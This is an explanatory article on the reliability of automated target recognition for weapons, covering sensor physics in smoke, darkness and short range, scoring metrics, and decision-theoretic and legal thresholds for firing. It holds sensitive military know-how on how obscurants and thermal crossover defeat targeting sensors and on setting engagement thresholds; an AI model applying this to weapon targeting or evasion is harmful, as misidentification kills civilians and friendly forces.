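# Reliability of automated target recognition in smoke, in low light and at short range

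## What automated target recognition does and when an identification is correct

Automated target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes of military interest, such as tank, truck or friendly vehicle. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) traces the field back to the detection of enemy aircraft in radar data during the Second World War, and notes that deep learning researchers call the same task object detection and classification. Armed forces want ATR mainly because it is fast. In *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (2011), Ratches, a former chief scientist of the US Army's night vision laboratory, says that a person using such software finds a target in roughly a tenth of the time it takes without it.

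A fast identification helps only if it is correct. "Correct" needs a definition because a system can find a vehicle and accurately label it a tank, but still be wrong about whose tank it is.

### From image to shot

When a T-72 (a Soviet-designed tank) comes out from behind a building at dusk, a sensor forms an image. The software reduces the noise in the image and marks the patches that stand out from their surroundings. It then compares the features of each patch with those of known vehicles and assigns a class. In the older systems that Ratches describes, these are separate stages, and the software makes the comparison against stored templates or models. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar sequence in radar systems from 1993 on, with a quick pass to discard empty ground, a closer look to separate real objects from clutter,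 and then classification. A modern neural network learns from labelled examples what each class looks like and can do most of this in one pass. It usually outputs a box around the object, a class name and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

Suppose the system gives "T-72" a score of 0.83. It compares that score with a preset threshold and either names the class if the score is above it (a declaration) or withholds an answer if the score is below it (a non-declaration). Ratches explains that evaluators choose the threshold from the detection probability they need and the false alarm rate they will accept. With a lower threshold, the system detects more real tanks but also mistakes more sheds and bushes for tanks, so the right setting depends on how serious each kind of error is. Separate calibration tests are needed to find out whether a score of 0.83 really means the system is right 83 times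 in 100.

The declaration is followed by a decision on whether to fire, and then by fire control, the equipment and procedures used to aim and authorise a shot at the identified target. Accurate aiming does not correct a wrong identification.

### Who acts on the answer

In aided recognition, the software draws boxes on a display, and an operator judges whether they are correct and what to do about them. In automatic use, the weapon acts on the output directly; Ratches gives the final phase of a missile seeker as the example. The same program could serve in either role, but its errors would have different consequences. In aided recognition, a false alarm first takes up the operator's attention, and Ratches reported in 2011 that false alarms in ground combat could be frequent enough for operators to switch the system off. The operator may also catch a misidentification, whereas in automatic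 use the weapon would act on it.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) finds no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, but US definitions rest on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also applies to guided munitions capable of automated target selection. The 2023 wording may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the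 directive.

### What the sensors record

A visible-light camera records reflected light, as the eye does, and its images become noisy when there is little of it. An image intensifier amplifies faint reflected light and works best in the near infrared, where there is more light at night than in the visible band.

A thermal imager records the radiation that warm objects emit in the mid-wave (3 to 5 micrometre) or long-wave (8 to 12 micrometre) infrared. It needs no light, which *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) gives as one reason for its wide use in surveillance. Its weakness is that the image changes with the object's temperature. *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric* (Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, 2004), a US Army report on how well people identify vehicles through imagers, shows a tank that has just been driven, with its engine and road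 wheels bright against the background. Once the tank has cooled, it is visible only if the operator turns up the gain, which also amplifies the noise.

Imaging radar sends out microwaves and builds a picture from the echoes. The usual kind is synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes collected along a flight path. SAR works in nearly all weather and light, but Zhou and colleagues point out that its images contain speckle and geometric distortion, and that ordinary computer vision methods do not always work on them. Smoke dims different wavelengths by very different amounts, so saying that a system "works in smoke" means little without specifying the sensor and the type of smoke.

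### Three levels of answer

Detection means determining that something is there. Recognition means placing it in a broad class, such as tanks. Identification means determining its specific type, such as a T-72, or that it is friendly. The terms come from research on human observers. In 1958, John Johnson, a US Army engineer, measured how much detail people needed for each level when looking through image intensifiers. According to *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991), Johnson did not define the levels, and Lucien Biberman supplied definitions later.

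Johnson's unit was the line pair, one dark and one light bar, counted across the target's smallest dimension. For nine targets, including tanks, a jeep and a standing soldier, the averages were 1.0 line pair for detection, 4.0 for recognition and 6.4 for identification. In 1974 Johnson and a co-author described such figures as averages for a 50% chance of success and lowered recognition to 3.0. Donohue criticizes the original experiments for providing no raw data, no description of the clutter behind the targets and no information about the observers. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, a 2015 report from Sandia National Laboratories, concludes that the criteria no longer reflect current research. The figures are not valid thresholds for software, but their order is still useful because an image can be good enough to show that a vehicle is there and far too poor to show which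 one.

The level also determines what counts as correct. In the Army tests that Vollmerhausen and Jacobs describe, an observer who mistook a T-72 for a Sheridan, an American light tank, was marked correct on recognition because both are tanks. On an identification test, calling a T-72 a T-62 was an error. A claim of "95% correct" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the level.

It says little without the list of alternatives, too. Guessing alone gets half the answers right when there are two classes and about 8% right when there are twelve. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs remove the effect of guessing with

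corrected score = (measured score − chance) / (1 − chance).

By that formula, a measured 60% becomes 40% on a three-class test and 56% on a twelve-class test. The similarity of the classes matters as well as their number. When experimenters took a set of twelve vehicles and removed three that each looked much like one of the remaining nine, observers did better on those nine with the same kind of imagery.

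### Why friend or foe is the harder question

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs argue that the range at which a given sensor lets a person identify a T-72 depends on which other tanks it could be confused with. Analysts who model sensors are often asked for that range without being told what the other tanks are, which makes the question incomplete. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq used T-72s, while Egypt, on the American side, owned both Soviet-built T-62s and American-built M60s. The T-62 looks much more like a T-72 than the M60 does, so the range at which a soldier could tell friend from foe depended on which tank the Egyptians had brought.

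Telling friend from enemy is easier when the two sides use different types of vehicle. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, so correctly identifying a tank as a T-72 does not establish which side it belongs to. That has to be determined from other information, such as markings, position, a radio exchange or knowledge of where one's own units are. An image classifier mostly learns the shape of a vehicle, which contains little of this information.

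*FDCT* (2025), which proposes a classifier combining several sensors, uses a public data set with ten classes, including "Pickup", "BMP2" and "T72" but not "friendly". Declaring a vehicle hostile from such a label requires a separate rule, such as that T-72s are hostile, and that rule can be wrong even when the label is correct. If a vehicle belongs to none of the classes, a classifier with a closed set of classes can only give it a wrong name or, if its score stays below the threshold, no name. One of the other data sets in *FDCT* has a class called "UNKNOWN" for its unknown vehicles, but this doesn't guarantee that software will put a new kind of vehicle there.

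Knowing a target's type hardly helps when the target is a person on foot. Ratches calls identifying intent one of the most difficult tasks of interest, because finding a human being may once have been enough, but the soldier must now also know whether that person is hostile.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Testers score an ATR system against ground truth, a record of where each object was and what it was. A box drawn by the system counts as a detection if it is close enough to the object's true position. Many current benchmarks require the overlap between the system's box and the true box to be at least half of the total area they cover together. Testers record the results in a confusion matrix, which shows how often the system gave each label to each type of object. The counts below are invented.

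| Actual object | Output "hostile tank" | Output "truck" | Output "friendly tank" | No detection | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile tank | 480 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 500 |
| Truck | 10 | 430 | 2 | 8 | 450 |
| Friendly tank | 25 | 3 | 20 | 2 | 50 |
| Background only | 15 | 9 | 4 | – | 28 |

Recall, calculated along a row, is the share of real objects of a class that the system finds and labels correctly. The system correctly labeled 480 of the 500 hostile tanks, so its recall for that class is 96%. Precision, calculated down a column, is the share of a given output that is correct. The system produced "hostile tank" 530 times and was right 480 times, so its precision for that output is 91%. It gave the correct class for 930 of all 1,000 vehicles, an overall accuracy of 93%, but labeled half of the friendly tanks hostile.

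The failure has little effect on the headline number because friendly tanks are only 5% of the test. Precision also depends on the mix of objects. If the same software kept the error rates in the table but the numbers of tanks were swapped, to 50 hostile and 500 friendly, the output "hostile tank" would be right 48 times out of 323, or 15%.

Both measures also change with the threshold, and average precision (AP) is an attempt to avoid this. The tester sorts all outputs for one class from most to least confident and records the precision so far each time another real object is found. Suppose the images contain four tanks and the system marks five boxes as tanks. In order of confidence, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The system misses the fourth tank, which contributes zero, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about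 0.69. Benchmarks smooth the precision-recall curve in different ways, which changes the result slightly. Most papers report the mean AP over all classes, called mAP.

mAP gives every class equal weight, which is an improvement on the 93%. It can still hide a bad one. Nine classes at 0.95 and one at 0.40 give an mAP of 0.895. And because AP sums up performance over many thresholds, it does not give the error rate at the single threshold a system uses in the field. Nor does it separate a friendly tank labelled hostile from a boulder labelled hostile; each is one wrong box. For judging the risk of misidentification the full confusion matrix, at the operating threshold, is worth far more than the average.

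### Why short range does not make it easy

Short range here means distances at which only seconds pass between the first usable image and the moment to fire. A vehicle that rounds a corner 150 metres away and approaches at 15 metres per second arrives in ten seconds. Detection, classification, any human check and aiming must all happen within that time.

At close range the object looks larger and blur matters less, but sharper images do not remove every error. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs found that groups of about twenty trained observers levelled off at 90% correct at close range. They could not link the remaining 10% error rate to image quality, training or apparent motivation, and did not know whether the same rate holds in the field. Donohue, summarising work by Herschel Self, reports that the effects of scene, briefing and observer on detection and recognition are clearest when viewing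 time is limited.

Short range also changes the image. A wall may cover half the vehicle, or the vehicle may overflow the frame, and a network trained on whole vehicles at a distance then has to classify images unlike its training examples. This difference between the conditions of training and those of use is called distribution shift. Ratches adds that in a city the threat can come from almost any direction, the timelines are short, and the task includes telling combatants from noncombatants. Short timelines leave little time to catch a mistake by taking a second look, or by making no declaration and waiting for a better image.

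### Kinds of evidence

Physical theory can show that an image holds too little information for any identification, but not that a particular program uses the information an image does hold. Decision theory provides a way to calculate how confident a system must be, given the consequences of errors. Benchmarks measure accuracy on recorded images with known answers, and experiments with smoke, darkness or hidden parts measure how quickly that accuracy falls under the conditions the experimenters chose. Calibration tests check whether the system's confidence falls along with its accuracy. Studies of operators measure how often people catch a wrong label. Field reports and accident investigations cover real combat, but they seldom include the number of correct identifications, which is needed to calculate an error rate.

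## Physical theory: what smoke, darkness and distance do to the image

Smoke reduces the contrast between a target and its background, darkness makes that contrast harder to distinguish from noise, and distance reduces the number of pixels the target covers. These effects can be calculated by hand, and the calculations explain why a system can work in one cloud of smoke and fail in another that looks the same to the eye.

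### Smoke and contrast

Smoke is made of small particles that absorb light or scatter it in new directions. Every metre of uniform smoke removes the same fraction of the light that is left, so transmittance, the share of the light that reaches the sensor, falls exponentially:

t = e^(−βd)

The Beer-Lambert law gives the transmittance of smoke, the fraction of light that passes through it, as t = e^(−βd). Here d is the length of the path through the smoke in metres, and β is the extinction coefficient, which measures how strongly each metre of smoke removes light of a given wavelength. A cloud 50 metres thick with β = 0.032 per metre has a transmittance of about 0.2. If the cloud is twice as thick, the transmittance is about 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

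In daylight the particles also scatter sunlight and skylight into the camera. This added light, called airlight, lies over target and background alike. The usual model of the recorded image is

I = tJ + (1 − t)A

where I is the brightness the camera records at a point, J is the brightness of that point in clear air, t is the transmittance, and A is the airlight, meaning the brightness of smoke too thick to see through.

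This example uses a background of brightness 0.4, a darker target of 0.2 and airlight of 0.8, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Contrast is the difference in brightness between background and target, divided by the brightness of the background. The last column gives the brightness difference in grey levels, for a camera that records 256 of them.

| Transmittance | Background | Target | Contrast | Difference in grey levels |
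| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (clear air) | 0.400 | 0.200 | 50% | 51 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 16.7% | 26 |
| 0.2 | 0.720 | 0.680 | 5.6% | 10 |
| 0.04 | 0.784 | 0.776 | 1.0% | 2 |

Software can stretch ten grey levels back over the full scale, but this multiplies the noise by the same factor. Similarly, Vollmerhausen and Jacobs write that enhancing a display's contrast extends an observer's range only if the noise is low.

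The brightness of the smoke matters as well as its thickness. Rearranging the model gives

C = C₀ / (1 + S(1/t − 1))

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air, C is the contrast through the smoke, and S is the airlight divided by the brightness of the background. In the example S is 2. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs use this formula for ordinary haze and list typical values of S, from 1.4 for desert under a clear sky to 25 for forest under overcast. At a transmittance of 0.2, those two values would reduce a 50% contrast to 7.6% and 0.5%. A test report that gives the transmittance but not the lighting therefore leaves out half of what determines the contrast.

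When black smoke absorbs light and scatters hardly any, A is close to zero. Target and background then dim in the same proportion, so the contrast stays at 50%. The camera receives less light, and noise becomes the problem.

### Why smoke may or may not block thermal infrared

How strongly a particle scatters light depends on its size relative to the wavelength. For particles much smaller than the wavelength, scattering is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the wavelength. Such particles scatter long-wave infrared at 10 micrometres about 100,000 times less than green light at 0.55 micrometres. Infrared's advantage in real smoke is far smaller, because absorption falls more slowly than scattering as wavelength increases and the particles vary in size.

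Even a modest reduction in β has a large effect on transmission, because β is in the exponent. Suppose a cloud has βd = 3 in visible light and a tenth of that in the long-wave infrared. It transmits 5% of the visible light and 74% of the infrared, so a person sees only smoke while a thermal imager produces a usable picture.

Some smoke and dust block both bands, either because the particles are as large as the infrared wavelengths, as fog droplets and coarse dust often are, or because their material absorbs strongly in the infrared. An absorbing cloud also emits thermal radiation, which replaces airlight in the equation. If the cloud has the same temperature as the background and a transmittance of 0.2, a vehicle 2 kelvin warmer than its surroundings appears only about 0.4 kelvin warmer. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs call thermal contrast of 1 to 3 kelvin moderately good and 0.1 to 0.3 kelvin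 poor. Smoke that is still hot from a fire can also be brighter in the thermal image than the vehicle behind it.

### Patchy smoke

The table assumes that smoke is uniform across the scene. In *Obscuration Effects Of Artillery-Produced Dust Clouds On Infrared Electro-Optical Systems*, Ebersole, Vaglio-Laurin and colleagues (1979) describe a battlefield where wind turbulence and rising warm air spread screening smoke, smoke from fires and dirt thrown up by explosions. Transmittance therefore varies across the image and from second to second.

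If the transmittance is 0.2 in front of the target and 0.3 in front of the background beside it, the model gives a brightness of 0.68 for both, and the target disappears. If the transmittance is 0.1 in front of the target and 0.3 beside it, the target is brighter than the background, although it was darker in clear air. Patches of smoke also create edges where there is no object. On an empty stretch of the same background, brightness changes by 0.08 where smoke of transmittance 0.1 meets smoke of 0.3, which is twice the change at the edge of the tank behind uniform smoke of 0.2. Software that detects outlines therefore has to distinguish the tank's edge from stronger false ones.

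Patchy smoke lets more light through on average than the same amount spread evenly. If all the smoke in a uniform cloud of transmittance 0.2 gathers in front of half the scene, that half has a transmittance of 0.04 and the other half is clear, so the average rises to 0.52. A gap at the right moment can reveal the whole vehicle. But identification depends much less on the average than on whether the gap is in front of the parts that distinguish one vehicle from another.

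### Low light

Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects an average of N photo-electrons (electrons that light releases in the detector) per exposure, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. This variation is noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N, or √N. A pixel that collects 10,000 photo-electrons has a ratio of 100, which falls to 10 with a hundredth of the light.

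How well a target can be told from its background depends roughly on C√N, the contrast multiplied by that ratio. At 50% contrast, this is 50 in the brighter case and 5 in the darker one. Smoke that reduces the contrast to 5.6% lowers these values to 5.6 and 0.56. With both smoke and darkness, the difference between tank and field is therefore smaller than the random variation of a single pixel, though neither alone would have hidden the tank.

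Averaging over many pixels recovers some of the lost signal-to-noise ratio. The average of a hundred pixels has ten times the signal-to-noise ratio of a single pixel. This works for a hull that covers hundreds of pixels, but not for a four-pixel gap between road wheels. As the light fades, the details needed for identification therefore disappear well before the vehicle does.

A real camera's signal-to-noise ratio is lower than √N, where N is the number of photo-electrons a pixel collects, because the electronics add noise that does not shrink with the light. If a pixel collects 100 photo-electrons and the electronics add noise equivalent to 20, the total noise is √(100 + 400), or about 22, and the ratio is about 4.5 instead of 10.

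An image intensifier avoids most of this by multiplying the electrons before any electronics read them. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs explain that a voltage inside the tube drives the photo-electrons into a plate with millions of microscopic channels, where each one knocks more electrons from the walls, and these strike a phosphor screen. The brightness gain is typically about 30,000. The multiplication adds noise, partly because some photo-electrons never enter a channel. Ideally a tube multiplies the photon noise by 1.4, but a typical one multiplies it by about 2. Doubling the noise reduces the signal-to-noise ratio as much as losing three quarters of the light would. More gain brightens the picture but doesn't recover any of that loss, and too much gain makes the picture sparkle.

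### When target and background have the same temperature

A thermal imager can distinguish a target from its background only if their temperatures differ. *Prediction of thermal crossover based on imaging measurements over the diurnal cycle* (2003) defines thermal crossover as the state in which the infrared signatures of two objects are indistinguishable. A parked vehicle and the ground beside it warm and cool at different rates, so their temperatures tend to cross twice a day, often in the hours after sunrise and around sunset. But according to *Target Detection over the Diurnal Cycle Using a Multispectral Infrared Sensor* (2016), crossover can happen at any time of day.

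People can be hard to detect in thermal images in the early afternoon. *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018), a study of thermal filming from the air with volunteers playing poachers, notes that the ground can be close to human temperature at solar noon and for several hours afterwards. On morning flights, 77%, 81% and 100% of the people were detected. The effect of temperature is hard to isolate because there were few flights, nobody kept detailed weather records, and the volunteers' hiding places changed. *WiSARD* (2023), a data set for wilderness search and rescue, includes a coastal scene with people on rocks. A detector using only thermal images missed them completely, while one using only visible light found them with high confidence.

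The evidence on thermal detection of vehicles is mixed. *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods* (2022) tested detectors on drone footage of a Virginia highway. The thermal-only models did poorly at noon. The authors attribute this to low thermal resolution and warm asphalt, but they did not test the two causes separately. Just after sunset the asphalt was still warm, yet a thermal-only model had the highest detection rate for oncoming traffic.

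*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection* (2026) examined the failures of YOLOv8, a widely used detector. In recordings with thermal crossover, an error measure rose from 0.377 to 0.653, the largest increase for any of the three scene properties compared. This effect cannot be fully separated from the effects of other target and scene features.

A vehicle that has been driving is less likely to vanish at crossover, when the target and background have the same average temperature. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs calculate thermal contrast from √(Δμ² + σ²), where Δμ is the difference between the two averages and σ is the spread of temperatures across the target. A hot engine and warm wheels keep σ large even when Δμ is zero, but the image may then show an engine and some wheels without a hull. *Performance Considerations In Automatic Target Recognition Systems For Infrared Images* (Benning, 1983)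 lists this kind of "random thermal signature" among the causes of poor recognition.

The background changes too. In *Caltech Aerial RGB-Thermal Dataset in the Wild* (2024), water is brighter than bare ground at some times of day and darker at others. A network trained only on afternoon images would be wrong about both at night.

### Distance and the Johnson criteria

A sensor's resolution is an angle. Suppose each pixel covers 0.1 milliradian, where one milliradian is the angle that an object 1 metre high fills at 1,000 metres. A tank about 2.3 metres high then fills 1.15 milliradians, or 11.5 pixels, at 2,000 metres. Johnson's unit, the line pair or cycle, needs at least two pixels, so the tank spans at most 5.75 cycles. At 200 metres, it spans at most 57.5 cycles.

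Johnson's averages (1.0, 4.0 and 6.4 cycles) apply only to a 50% chance of success. To predict other chances, analysts use a curve that *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* traces to a 1974 paper by Lawson and Johnson:

P = r^E / (1 + r^E), with E = 2.7 + 0.7r

where P is the probability of success and r is the number of cycles on the target divided by the number needed for 50%. At 2,000 metres the formula gives near certainty for detection, 79% for recognition and 41% for identification. At 200 metres all three are practically 100%.

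Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers (2001), in *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems*, report that the Army drew its original curve freehand through field data and shifted the same curve sideways for each task. For a given probability, the predicted range was generally within 20% of the range measured in the field. That is good for such a simple method, but the conditions were favourable. Johnson's first targets had fairly high contrast, and observers in the field tests answered only when they were very confident, which kept false alarms extremely rare. Their task therefore differed from that of a detector with a low threshold.

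A more basic fault is that the method uses only the finest bar pattern an observer can make out. Two imagers with the same finest pattern therefore get the same score, even if one shows all the coarser detail far more clearly. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004) called the method "fundamentally flawed" for this reason in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*.

Their replacement, the targeting task performance (TTP) metric, adds up how clearly the observer sees detail of every size:

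TTP = ∫ √(C / CTF(ξ)) dξ

The spatial frequency ξ is the fineness of detail in cycles per milliradian. C is the target's contrast at the sensor, and CTF(ξ) is the lowest contrast at which a viewer using the imager can see bars of that fineness. The integral covers the frequencies at which C is above that threshold. Johnson's method amounts to replacing the square root with 1. Suppose two imagers both reach 5 cycles per milliradian, but the target's contrast is 4 times the threshold in one and 16 times in the other at every frequency below that. Both score 5 under Johnson's method, but their TTP values are 10 and 20.

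To get the probability that an observer will succeed, the analyst multiplies TTP by the target's size (the square root of its visible area), divides by its range, and compares the result with V50. V50 is the value at which observers succeed half the time, after a correction for guessing. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs give a V50 of 14.5 for telling tanks, trucks and armoured personnel carriers apart, and 23.3 for identifying twelve tracked vehicles.

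The metric also connects distance with smoke. If smoke cuts contrast from 50% to 5.6%, C falls by a factor of 9 and its square root by a factor of 3. With the same threshold curve, TTP falls to at most a third of its original value, and lower if some fine detail drops below the threshold. Moving ten times closer more than makes up for a threefold loss, but it does not help if the smoke between sensor and target is thick enough to push every frequency below the threshold.

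Neither method accounts for everything in the scene. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs report that clutter (background objects that resemble targets) can change the range at which people find a target by a factor of four, more than almost any sensor design choice. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* concludes that no existing model accurately predicts detection in all types of bad weather.

### What limits the image at short range

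With 57.5 cycles on the target, a sharper sensor would add little. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* describes a 1969 experiment by Levine and colleagues in which people identified aircraft at different resolutions. Their performance improved up to 12 scan lines across the target, roughly 6 cycles, and not significantly beyond that. Moving closer removes only one of the causes of poor recognition that Benning listed in 1983, which is too few pixels on the target. An unknown viewing angle and unsuitable training data remain.

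Part of the target may be missing from the image, either because it lies outside the field of view or because something blocks it. A sensor 640 pixels wide with 0.1 milliradian pixels has a field of view 64 milliradians across, so a vehicle 7 metres long, seen from the side, no longer fits once it is closer than about 110 metres. At 20 metres the image shows 1.3 metres of it. A wider lens would fit more in at the cost of resolution, but would not reveal parts hidden behind a wall. Recognition depends on which part is visible, and extra pixels on the rest of the target do not make up for a hidden distinguishing part. In a 1970 study of aircraft recognition, also described in the Sandia history, observers had to make out the engine intakes and the position of the fuselage to identify an F-100, an American fighter.

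Motion blur also becomes visible at short range. A vehicle crossing the view at 15 metres per second moves 0.15 metres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, which is less than one pixel at 2,000 metres but 7.5 pixels at 200 metres. Bars that repeat every 0.15 metres along the direction of travel then blur into an even grey, which limits detail in that direction to about 15 cycles over 2.3 metres, however fine the pixels are. At night a camera might expose four times as long to double its signal-to-noise ratio. The smear is then 0.6 metres long and the limit falls below 4 cycles, less than Johnson's average for identification. A camera that turns smoothly with the vehicle avoids much of this smear, but camera shake adds more.

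The third change is in scale and perspective. The object that was 11.5 pixels high at 2,000 metres is 1,150 pixels high at 20 metres, which is more than many sensors have from top to bottom. Software can shrink the image until the object is the size it has in the training images, but it cannot undo the change in shape. When a vehicle 7 metres long faces a camera 20 metres away, its front appears 35% larger relative to its rear than it would from far off, compared with 0.35% at 2,000 metres. Training images taken from a distance contain no vehicles with the proportions seen at 20 metres.

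### Why the criteria do not transfer to neural networks

Both the Johnson criteria and the TTP metric are calibrated to human observers. TTP's threshold curve is based on measurements of human eyesight, and V50 comes from tests with trained observers. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs say the only objective way to find V50 for a new group of targets is by experiment, although comparison with known groups gives good estimates. Their predictions are averages over ten to twenty observers, and individuals differ widely. In a 1969 study of letter and number recognition, which the Sandia history summarises, individual scores ranged from 50% to 97%.

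A network could do better than these criteria predict, because it reads the sensor's values directly and is not limited by a dim display or the eye's weakness at low contrast. It could also do much worse. In one of the Army's experiments, tiny detectors spaced far apart produced images in which the vehicles' shapes and internal details were visibly distorted. Human observers lost only 27% of their range, a loss the model predicted from the properties of the imager. The model does not imply that a network trained on clean images would perform as well as they did with the same distortion.

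If smoke, noise or pixel size has erased the only details that distinguish two tanks, any remaining differences between their images are random, and no classifier can tell which is which using the images alone. A classifier can still label either tank as a specific type with a high confidence score.

Above that limit, an analyst could measure a V50 for a particular network, as the Army did for its observers. The result would hold for that network, that list of vehicles and that kind of degradation, and retraining the network could change it.

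## Decision theory: how sure a system must be before firing

Smoke and darkness usually leave enough of an image for a system to give an answer, but that answer may be wrong, and someone has to decide whether it is good enough to fire on. Decision theory separates how likely the object is to be hostile from how likely it should be before anyone fires. That threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

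### Base rates

Suppose software classifies objects on a road where 1 in 20 is hostile. It flags 95% of the hostile objects and 5% of the rest. Out of 2,000 objects, 100 are hostile, and the software flags 95 of them. It also flags 95 of the 1,900 others. Half of all flags are therefore wrong, even though the software classifies 95% of the objects correctly.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for any set of rates:

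P(hostile | flag) = db / (db + f(1 − b))

Here b is the base rate (the share of objects that are hostile), d is the share of hostile objects that the software flags, and f is the share of non-hostile objects that it flags.

If smoke changes d to 70% and f to 15%, the software flags 70 hostile objects and 285 others, so only about 20% of its flags are correct. Overall accuracy falls much less, from 95% to 84%, but it is a poor measure here because software that never flagged anything would be right about 95% of the objects on this road.

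The calculation is easier in odds. Before a flag, the odds that an object is hostile are 1 to 19. A flag multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, d/f, which is 19 in clear air and about 4.7 in smoke. On a road where half the objects are hostile, the odds start at 1 to 1, and a flag in smoke is right 82% of the time, compared with 20% when the odds start at 1 to 19.

### A threshold from costs

The general rule, as Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states it, is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that the object is hostile, C_wrong the cost of firing at something that is not, and C_missed the cost of holding fire on something that is. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Firing is cheaper only if

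p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

If a wrong shot is 20 times as bad as a missed hostile, the threshold for firing is a 20/21 probability, or about 0.95, that the target is hostile. On average, one in every 21 shots taken at exactly this threshold would be wrong.

The last column below shows how rare false alarms must be for a flag alone to justify firing. It assumes that 1 in 20 objects on the road is hostile and that the software flags 95% of the hostile ones.

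| C_wrong : C_missed | Threshold | Highest tolerable false alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 4 : 1 | 0.80 | 1.25% |
| 20 : 1 | 0.95 | 0.25% |
| 100 : 1 | 0.99 | 0.05% |

At 20 to 1, the software in the example would have to cut its false alarms in clear air to a twentieth of their current level. Even without that cut, some individual objects could pass the threshold, because the software flags objects with both weak and strong scores, and a very high score is better evidence than a flag alone.

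The probability that an object is hostile is not always enough to decide whether to fire. Suppose the loss is 100 for firing at a friendly tank, 1 for firing at a boulder and 5 for missing a hostile tank. One object is hostile with probability 0.90, a boulder with probability 0.09 and a friendly tank with probability 0.01. The expected loss is 1.09 for firing and 4.5 for holding fire, so the system should fire. Another object is also hostile with probability 0.90, but is otherwise a friendly tank. The expected loss from firing is now 10, while that from holding fire is still 4.5, so the system should hold fire.

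### Who sets the ratio

No treaty sets a numerical threshold for how certain an attacker must be before firing. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) traces how the drafters debated this question and left it unsettled. The US military requires "positive identification", which it defines as reasonable certainty that the target is legitimate, but it doesn't give a figure either.

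Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that armed forces using AI will have to define the exact level of certainty that counts as the absence of doubt. He offers 80% as an example and 50% as the minimum, and accepts that the level may vary with the situation and the target. Under the formula, 80% means that a wrong shot is four times as bad as a missed target, and 50% means that they are equally bad. If nobody explicitly chooses a level, the engineers choose one by default, because a two-class system that simply reports the more probable class treats the two errors as equally bad.

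Schmitt and Schauss reach nearly the same formula through legal analysis. In their framework, an attack is lawful when the value of its desired effect, times the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm, times the probability of causing it. Both probabilities depend on whether the identification is right. If a hit is equally likely whether the identification is right or wrong, their inequality reduces to the threshold above, except that they also discount the value of the attack by the chance that destroying the target brings the effect the attacker wants. If that chance is one half, a harm-to-value ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 8 to 1 and the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.89. They warn against applying their formulas mechanically and name no threshold of their own.

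Self-defence lowers the ratio by raising C_missed. If a hostile tank is about to fire on a crew, missing it might do ten times the usual harm, so a ratio of 20 to 1 becomes 2 to 1 and the threshold drops to 0.67. British doctrine leaves room for this, because the UK manual, according to Schmitt and Schauss, says that the rule of doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. But C_missed should include only the harm that holding fire would allow. A tank driving away threatens the crew less than one turning its gun towards them, and an uncrewed weapon has no crew to lose, though it may be protecting people nearby.

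### The objection to trading lives

Taken further, the self-defence argument makes the formula's threshold troublingly low. If one approaching person might kill a crew of four, and each life counts equally, the ratio is 1 to 4 and the threshold is 0.2, so the crew could shoot someone who was 80% likely to be a civilian. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, makes this objection to balancing in general, arguing that it would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians.

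Haque instead proposes a minimum level of certainty that no military benefit can override. A soldier must reasonably believe that the person is a combatant. As Schmitt and Schauss describe his position, the evidence must clearly favour that conclusion and be substantial enough to justify holding any belief at all. The second condition matters in smoke, where a blurred patch may look more like a tank than a truck but still provide too little evidence to justify a belief. Above the minimum, the certainty required depends on the consequences of error, and killing an innocent person weighs more than failing to prevent a death. A soldier therefore needs the highest level of certainty to fire on three armed men who pose no immediate threat, but only the minimum if they seem about to attack a much larger group. Schmitt and Schauss reply that Haque brings in ideas from outside the law, and they prefer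 to balance military need against humanitarian concerns directly.

The minimum is easy to add to the formula. The system should fire only if p exceeds both the minimum and the cost threshold. At 20 to 1, the cost threshold is already higher than a minimum somewhat above one half, so the minimum changes nothing. It takes effect when missing a target is judged nearly as bad as a wrong shot, or worse, and the formula alone is hardest to defend in those cases.

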